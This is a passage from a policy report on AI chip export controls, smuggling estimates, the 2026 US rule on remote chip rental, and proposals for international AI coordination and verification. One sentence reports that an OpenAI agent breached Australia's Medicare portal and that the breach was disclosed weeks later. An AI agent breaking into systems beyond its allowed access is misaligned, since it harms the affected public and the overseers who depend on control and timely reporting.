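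Guaranteed access would be cheaper than a national model, but an American developer can't promise to ignore its own government. Foreign customers would need a commitment from Washington, which a later administration might withdraw. A European model trained on Nvidia chips would also depend on the United States, but less immediately. If Washington stopped chip deliveries, Europe would still have the model and the chips already installed, whereas it lost access to Fable 5 within hours. A country without a frontier model could still keep a weaker national or open-weight model ready for its hospitals and public offices to use in an emergency.

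### Did the order slow diffusion or help substitutes?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order encouraged foreign customers to look elsewhere and that what followed was not a coincidence. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as available regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls.

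Z.ai's advertising may well have been a response to the order, and the order could have helped GLM-5.2 find customers, but Z.ai couldn't have trained a near-frontier model overnight in response to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Chinese open-weight models reached about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter. That growth began in late 2024, so the order can't explain most of it.

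For 18 days, the order stopped customers from using Fable 5 and competitors from distilling it. A pause like that could give a developer time to repair a dangerous fault. But it is short compared with the lag between open and closed models, which UK AISI found to be four to seven months on cyber tasks. A ban lasting several months might keep more capability from rivals, but it would also give foreign customers more time and reason to replace the American model.

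If the order did lasting damage, foreign companies should have moved from American models to open-weight or national ones faster after June 2026 than before. OpenRouter's figures alone can't show this, because many of those customers were already switching to save money.

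## 2023 to November 2026: smuggled chips, rented chips and the rule on remote access

In June 2026 the US government treated the use of a model as an export, and in November it did something similar with the use of chips. Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy Nvidia's best AI chips had been getting them from smugglers or renting them in data centres outside China. Smuggling was a crime under US law, but BIS had led companies to believe that renting was generally legal.

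### Estimates of smuggling

Analysts who estimate chip smuggling start with the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found, then guess how many were missed. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), modelled two channels for 2024. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and ship them on. In the other, cloud companies that serve as fronts buy large lots and forward part of them. CNAS gave each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, a range of plausible values and ran simulations that drew from those ranges at random. The middle result was 140,000 chips, with results ranging from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the middle figure, smuggling would have supplied about a tenth of the training compute that China acquired that year.

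Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimated the total smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 in two ways. On the export side, it added up the alleged diversions, discounted the doubtful ones and scaled up the result to allow for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the amount each probably sold, which gave 700,000. Its overall estimate of 660,000 is a weighted blend of the two.

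The two results are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The export-side figure also depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, a total of 530,000 implies that about 130,000 of the chips in known cases reached China. The same 130,000 would imply a total of about 1.3 million if only 10% of smuggling came to light, and about 165,000 if 80% did.

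Customs records provide a separate clue to smuggling. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Importing these chips isn't a crime in China, so a Chinese buyer has less reason to hide them than the exporter does. At the prices alleged in the largest US prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may have contained chips that were legal to sell.

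### The cases behind the estimates

The allegations on Epoch AI's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that.

| Case | Alleged amount (H100-equivalents) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Press investigation |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | Singapore fraud charges |
| Several brokers in China | 9,200 | Press interviews |
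| Hao Global | 1,800 | US plea agreement |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | US criminal charges |
| Janford Realtor | 130 | US criminal charges |

In March 2026 US prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent them on to China. The indictment traces only $510 million worth to China, all from April and May 2025, although prosecutors believe most of the servers ended up there. In the Hao Global case, the Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025. Courts had ruled on few of the other allegations when Epoch AI made its list, so the best-proven cases cover a very small share of the estimated total.

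### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, rents out chips in Malaysia and other South-East Asian countries to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press report *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The suspicion rests largely on a gap between two chip counts. Press reports quoted by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had recorded only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

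The missing 50,000 chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia hadn't checked. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. Later reports put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Deals of that size would make an unexplained gap more serious, but they don't show where the chips went.

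Renting the chips to Chinese companies was apparently legal, although sending them to China without a licence would have been illegal. Megaspeed's ownership was also in question. If its ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers would have needed a licence for every chip under the headquarters test.

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without a conviction if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security. Listing Megaspeed would have stopped further deliveries while the investigation continued. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced criticism for not listing the company. A listing could have ruined an innocent company, but a regulator that waits for proof may act too late, because a buyer can take delivery of tens of thousands of chips in the meantime.

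### Why companies could rent what they couldn't buy

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the cloud provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. The headquarters test of October 2023 covered chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, but didn't expressly cover a customer who rented chips without taking possession of them. In May 2025 BIS warned providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for weapons or military intelligence, but Chinese customers could still rent chips for ordinary commercial training.

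Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. At the time, Chinese companies could legally rent chips even inside the United States.

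A customer renting chips normally sends its code and data over a network and downloads the trained model. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who instead flew to Malaysia with their data on hard drives and used about 300 rented servers. The Journal also reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was accessing about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta through the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. That December the Financial Times reported that Tencent had used an intermediary to secure much of the capacity of about 15,000 Blackwell chips belonging to Datasection, a Japanese company with a data centre in Osaka.

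These were commercial arrangements, but at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had also tried to get restricted American technology through foreign cloud services, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

According to Singh, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's estimate for November 2026 was about a fifth. Both estimates are rough because, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and apparently don't tell the US government either.

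### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on 16 November 2026 to close this route, and it took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own rule, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was divided. The rule is an "interim final" rule, so it applied before the public could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

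Under the main provision, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies, or others from arms-embargoed countries or Macau, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". This is the sum of the TPP ratings of the chips they can use. National Law Review worked out what that means in hardware:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds the limit |
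|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The Indosat deal would have been almost seven times the limit. The limit is also less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import each year without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tries to prevent companies from avoiding the limit by dividing up their capacity or hiding their tenants:

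- Linked data centres count as one. These are sites that share work and resources over a network, even if they are far apart.
- Indirect access counts. If a Thai company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, the capacity counts as Chinese, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.
- The seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another covered country owns or controls them.
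- If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows about the restricted use. The seller must resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships.
- A data centre that takes on Chinese tenants later needs a licence if they push it over the limit, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Sellers must warn their customers about this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

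A data centre that was already over the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future supplies. That could be too little time, since an ordinary application can take 90 days or longer. Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no licence by the deadline.

Chips that only run commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on online shops and social networks, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, so ByteDance could rent chips to choose which videos a TikTok user sees, but not to generate videos. BIS would have to rely largely on the operator to notice if a tenant switched from one use to the other.

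### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is unusually high. Exports to about 45 countries now need such a licence. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

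Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a country licence. Their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report on the chips, buyers and end users. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to buy 1,000 H100s for a site in Johor, but Microsoft doesn't need one for a neighbouring site. This gives American operators a commercial advantage and Washington more companies it can regulate directly. American operators are still subject to the limit on Chinese tenants.

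BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tougher licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. It also tightened the checks on foundries to make it harder for Chinese designers to have their AI chips made in a third country. These checks also affect some friendly countries. Israeli chip designers, for example, can't use the temporary "authorised" status and need full approval from BIS, according to Holland & Knight.

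Finally, the rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on closed model weights. The United States therefore tightened controls on the chips that train frontier models but gave up its only general licence requirement for exporting the models' weights.

### Was renting ever legal?

BIS also claims that many of the old rental deals were illegal all along. It now interprets "for an entity" in the 2023 rule as including chips shipped on behalf of a Chinese company that will remotely use more than half of a data centre's compute. It wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

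This is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that computing services were outside its control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deals "contestable". They also create a second limit, with no minimum size. A foreign data centre with 400 H100s is well below 12 million TPP, but its supplier could still need a licence if one Chinese tenant will use 60% of it.

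BIS's authority over rental in general is also uncertain. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud access, and WilmerHale observes that it then issued the rule even though the bill had not become law. BIS can reply that it is only setting conditions on the chips a service uses, not regulating the service. That argument is strongest for new shipments and weaker for chips that have been in a Malaysian data centre for two years, because BIS has to treat a change of tenant as a "transfer" of hardware that hasn't moved. A lawsuit would face obstacles, because the 2018 export control act exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review.

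### What 758 chips can train

At 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would perform 758 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.0 × 10^17, operations per second. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they would perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Training total | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek V3) | About 4 months |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | About 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP (Californian threshold) | Over 10 years |

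The limit would therefore prevent a Chinese company from training a model at the American frontier in one rented cluster, but not from training another model like V3. It is also looser than the table suggests, because an H100 works twice as fast at 8 bits, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training, while its TPP stays the same. If a company training at 8 bits still achieved 40% of the rated speed, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months.

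Later stages of training need much less compute. The exchanges that Anthropic accused Chinese developers of collecting from Claude would total perhaps 160 billion tokens. Training a model of V3's size on that much text takes about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or a day and a half on 758 H100s. 758 H200s could hold up to 75 copies of Kimi K3 in memory, though a working service would need some of that memory for users' requests. A tenant below the limit could therefore distil a model, run many experiments and serve a fair number of customers.

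### Gaps in the rule

A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers. It would struggle to combine them for one training run, because that needs fast connections that would probably make the sites "linked". It could use them for separate experiments and for serving customers, which don't need those connections.

The rule leaves a larger gap for American data centres. It covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, and chips installed in Virginia have never left the United States. As National Law Review points out, the rule doesn't by its terms cover a Chinese company that rents them. It also doesn't require the American operator to report what a Chinese tenant trains, although the US government can watch an American operator more closely than a Malaysian one.

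Customers from other countries face no limit on how many chips they can rent. Once its provider has the chips, a Malaysian or Brazilian developer can rent 50,000 of them, and the rule doesn't require anyone to test the resulting model or report an accident.

Some analysts would have preferred to keep renting chips to China. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in a CNAS commentary that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them, because a provider can cut off a customer. Renting also gives the provider a chance to see who is using a lot of compute and to set conditions. Supporters of the rule can answer that the customer keeps any model it has already trained, and that providers have shared little of what they see. Since BIS reviews applications case by case, it could license some Chinese customers on condition that the data centre reports large training runs.

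### Responses in Asia and in the industry

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Power records are a useful check on whether the imported chips are there. If 50,000 chips drawing about 1,000 watts each were missing, a data centre would use some 50 megawatts less than expected at full load.

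Singapore's government said in 2025 that it had no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but wouldn't condone companies that used Singapore to get around them. Its prosecutors have so far relied on local fraud law. In February 2025 they charged three men with deceiving server suppliers, in cases that involve $390 million of transactions. Fraud law applies when a buyer lies about where the servers are going, but it wouldn't reach a Singapore company that openly rents chips to a Chinese tenant.

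Chinese companies expect to lose compute, and Tencent has already warned of delays to its models. Foreign data centres could also come under pressure from Beijing, which has laws against helping to enforce foreign sanctions. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies could break Chinese law by following American guidance against the use of Huawei's AI chips. If Beijing applied the same reasoning to remote access, a data centre that cut off its Chinese customers to comply with the American rule might face penalties in China.

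The immediate problem for the industry is paperwork, because a server manufacturer may now have to find out who owns its customer's customers, with whom it has no contract. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the compute for Chinese tenants separate, and that companies use the comment period to question the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites.

### Can the agency enforce it?

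BIS was short of money even before it took on this work. CNAS reported in 2025 that the agency's budget was $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement, and that smugglers in just three cases had probably made $140 million in profit. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the agency for 2026. The new rule adds licence applications from five countries, monthly reports, filings on recommender systems and many requests from existing data centres.

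A larger budget would pay for more inspectors, but they would still have to know where to look. CNAS therefore proposes that chips report their own location. Each chip would hold a secret key. A trusted server would send it a random message, and the chip would sign the message and return it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

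If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Johor, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a slow connection in Johor, so the owner would have to prove its location in another way.

Smugglers could keep the chips offline or try to extract the keys. Supporters reply that the checks would still help, because inspectors could start with the chips that stop responding. By December 2025 Nvidia had developed location software for its customers, according to Reuters, but installing it was optional, so smugglers won't use it. CNAS suggests that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of export licences.

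Buyers may also fear that a foreign government could use a chip that reports its location to spy on them, or could switch the chip off. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about this in July 2025, and the company denied that its chips had back doors. A location check doesn't require a way to disable the chip, but customers would want independent experts to confirm that there isn't one. Location checks also don't prevent remote rental, because a chip in Johor passes the check even if everyone using it is in Hangzhou.

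### Bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips and make sellers report suspected diversion. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from April 2025, would reward people who report violations. CNAS supports such rewards and points to a similar programme for securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties and has helped the government collect at least $7 billion since 2011. Rewards may work less well for chips if the offenders are shell companies abroad with no money to seize.

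The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for the November rule, and could give BIS grounds to control Chinese companies' use of data centres inside the United States. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued the rule. Supporters would have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

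## 2023 to December 2026: proposals and talks on coordination

American export controls restrict who can get American technology, but not what OpenAI trains in Texas or what G42 trains for the Emirati government. Since 2023, researchers and AI executives have proposed ways to hold several countries to the same rules. Governments have held summits, set up UN bodies and opened talks between Washington and Beijing, but no country has yet accepted an international limit on AI training.

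### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization, which would work like this:

- Member states agree on minimum standards for how a government oversees its civilian AI developers.
- The organisation examines each country's laws, regulators and enforcement, and certifies the country if they are good enough. It doesn't certify individual companies.
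- Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

Aviation already has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation authorities, and the United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home country's authority falls short of ICAO standards. A government that attracts airlines with lax inspections therefore risks limiting where they can fly. Under the AI version, a country with an impressive law but no competent regulator would fail, and a developer that moved there would lose its customers in member countries.

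The scheme is weakest against the countries that matter most. The United States has no binding federal duties for frontier developers, so a strict organisation would have to refuse it a certificate. Members would then have to give up most of the world's best AI services or exempt the United States from the rules. Customs officers also can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design an imported machine. And because the scheme leaves out military AI, a government could continue a dangerous project under its defence ministry.

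### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They fear that a state whose AI is far ahead could disarm its rivals, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could begin by spying on it, then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training, then attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. If every government expects this, none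 should try to race far ahead. To make the deterrence more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments build large data centres away from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

A state would find it hard to know when to strike. It would have to attack first, based on its own guess about what a rival's unfinished model will be able to do, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Striking early risks a war over an ordinary commercial product, but by the time of a later strike the rival may have copied the weights to other sites. The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 showed that such buildings are easy to hit, but not that hitting them would stop a developer with copies elsewhere.

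Sabotage also wouldn't make anyone's own AI easier to control. Wang wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### A treaty that caps training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would:

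- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP;
- allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under supervision;
- put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a registered site that inspectors can monitor;
- prohibit research that would undermine these limits, such as work on methods that need much less compute.

People could go on using existing models, but the limit on training new ones is low. DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times as much compute as the limit allows, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 38 times as much. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins. Someone with an unregistered cluster that size could therefore soon train a model that should have been supervised, but would struggle to break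 the ban.

Under MIRI's draft, members would punish violations with sanctions and trade restrictions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or force against a state that kept building. The threat is much the same as in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the draft sets a limit in advance, so governments would have less reason to guess when an attack was coming.

A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker as training methods improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what today takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, an amount above the EU's threshold. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well, but officials would then have to control which ideas people can pursue.

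MIRI accepts that there isn't enough political support for its proposed treaty. VOA reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Some members of Congress disagree with him, including Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### An agreed pace

Milder proposals have come from inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking leading developers and governments to agree on how fast to advance AI. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate on the pace of progress, while governments cooperated worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match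 it.

Embedded evaluators could see a model while the company was using it only internally. At that stage, most national laws give regulators little information and no veto. The evaluators would also give each company some evidence that its competitors were keeping their promises, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests would help to sustain a slower pace. But evaluators can't stop a company, and nothing in the plan penalises a developer that speeds up again. Like the White House accord, the plan depends on companies keeping promises that no court will enforce.

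The main objection is that developers that don't join could overtake those that do. The best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so if American companies paused for a year while their Chinese competitors carried on, they could lose the lead. In the race models, too, the size of a leader's lead limits how cautious it can be. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products may be acting as a cartel unless a government authorises the agreement.

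### What inspectors would have to find

A treaty like MIRI's would require inspectors to find undeclared clusters and check what the declared ones are running. A state running H100s at 40% of their rated speed would need about 8,000 of them to train a 10^26 FLOP model in a year. At around 1,000 watts each, they would draw 8 megawatts, which a factory could use without attracting attention. A 10^24 FLOP run would take only 80 H100s and as much electricity as some 60 American homes.

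Existing chips are a particular problem because nobody has a full list of them. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by more than 160 times the number a hidden 10^26 FLOP training run would need. Even if China declared every chip it knew about, inspectors couldn't confirm that the list was complete.

Checking a declared data centre is easier in principle. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit explained how a developer could prove what it had trained. The developer would regularly save the weights during training, record a digital fingerprint of each saved copy and keep the data used in between. An inspector would pick some of the stretches between saved copies at random, rerun them and check that the results match the saved weights. If a tenth of the stretches are false, an inspector who reruns 30 has about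 a 4% chance of missing them all (0.9^30). The inspector would still need to know that the chips hadn't been training something else as well.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods are largely independent, so a state that cheated would have to evade all of them. If they were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a state would evade all six less than 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually work, but warn that nobody has built or properly tested many of the tools.

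| Tool | What it can show | Status in December 2026 | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, customs and power records | Large undeclared sites | In use | Spread the chips among ordinary buildings |
| Chip-location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Optional software from Nvidia | Keep chips offline, or use domestic ones |
| Devices that monitor networks and power | Whether chips are working together on training | Needs development and testing | Tamper with the devices or add hidden cables |
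| Rerunning parts of the training | Whether a declared run matches its record | Research stage | Train the real model elsewhere |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Some national laws, no international scheme | Threaten employees or their families |

Inspections also expose secrets. A developer wouldn't want a foreign official to copy its weights or training data, and the official's government would have good reason to try. One answer is to do the reruns in a secure room that both sides have checked and let only the result, "match" or "no match", leave it. Each side would have to trust the room's hardware, which is difficult when one of them makes most of the chips.

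A state outside the agreement wouldn't have to admit inspectors. It could buy smuggled chips, download open weights and invite developers who wanted to avoid the limit. Members could monitor it from outside and refuse to sell it new hardware, but the chips it already had would stay useful for years.

### Summits and UN bodies

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on the most capable models. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a level that each company set for itself.

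After that the summits paid more attention to investment and access, and their declarations gained signatures as the commitments in them weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the UK refused. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said in New Delhi that his government rejected global governance of AI.

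In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts are to report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a developer or bind a government, and the panel's remit excludes military AI. A 2024 Council of Europe convention binds the countries that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not national defence.

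China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. It presented the organisation as a way to share AI technology with developing countries and coordinate rules. That appeals to governments that want models and training more than restrictions. But the proposal didn't include inspections or a cap on model training, and an organisation based in Shanghai would struggle to win the US government's trust.

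### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the Chinese side used them partly to protest American technology restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The agreement was specific but had no means of verification.

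The second Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | The same |
| Washington, September | Channel for AI incidents; faster work on military crisis communications | The same, with the next dialogue due by November |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi calls for closer communication on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control | Trump says both leaders favour guardrails; Bessent reports agreement on human involvement in military decisions |

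The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reported that Beijing confirmed the May agreement after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gave no agenda or date. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute linked the progress to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos that spring. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, she wrote that Chinese officials first dismissed the model's abilities as hype, then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and leave Chinese networks exposed. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

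At the White House in September 2026, Xi urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described as progress but not a breakthrough. The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

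Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Governments can also only pass on information they have. OpenAI documented its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal four weeks before it told Australia, and no federal law requires American developers to report such incidents to Washington. The channel would work better if both countries required developers to report incidents to their own governments.

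On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be useful even without much trust, because a country can share a method of testing for dangerous cyber skills without sharing the model. The countries would still keep some details secret, since a detailed test for hacking ability also shows what a good attack looks like.

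### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US rule on rented chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. Xinhua's account doesn't mention guardrails or military AI.

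The American account came from interviews and press remarks. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC these would be minimum guardrails and that the leaders hadn't discussed a definition. Without a definition, the term could cover anything from a telephone line to a ban on certain models.

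The next day Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI. According to the Straits Times, he first said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not if an officer had approved the operation that morning. VOA reported that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. The US government had not yet released its own account of the meeting when NDTV published its report.

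The military agreement is weaker than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons because only one side has described it in public, and that side's descriptions differ from one another. The two presidents may well have agreed on the principle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, he said, which gives them a reason to keep any human check brief.

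Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with President Putin that day, promising a dialogue on nuclear risks but setting no date for it. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

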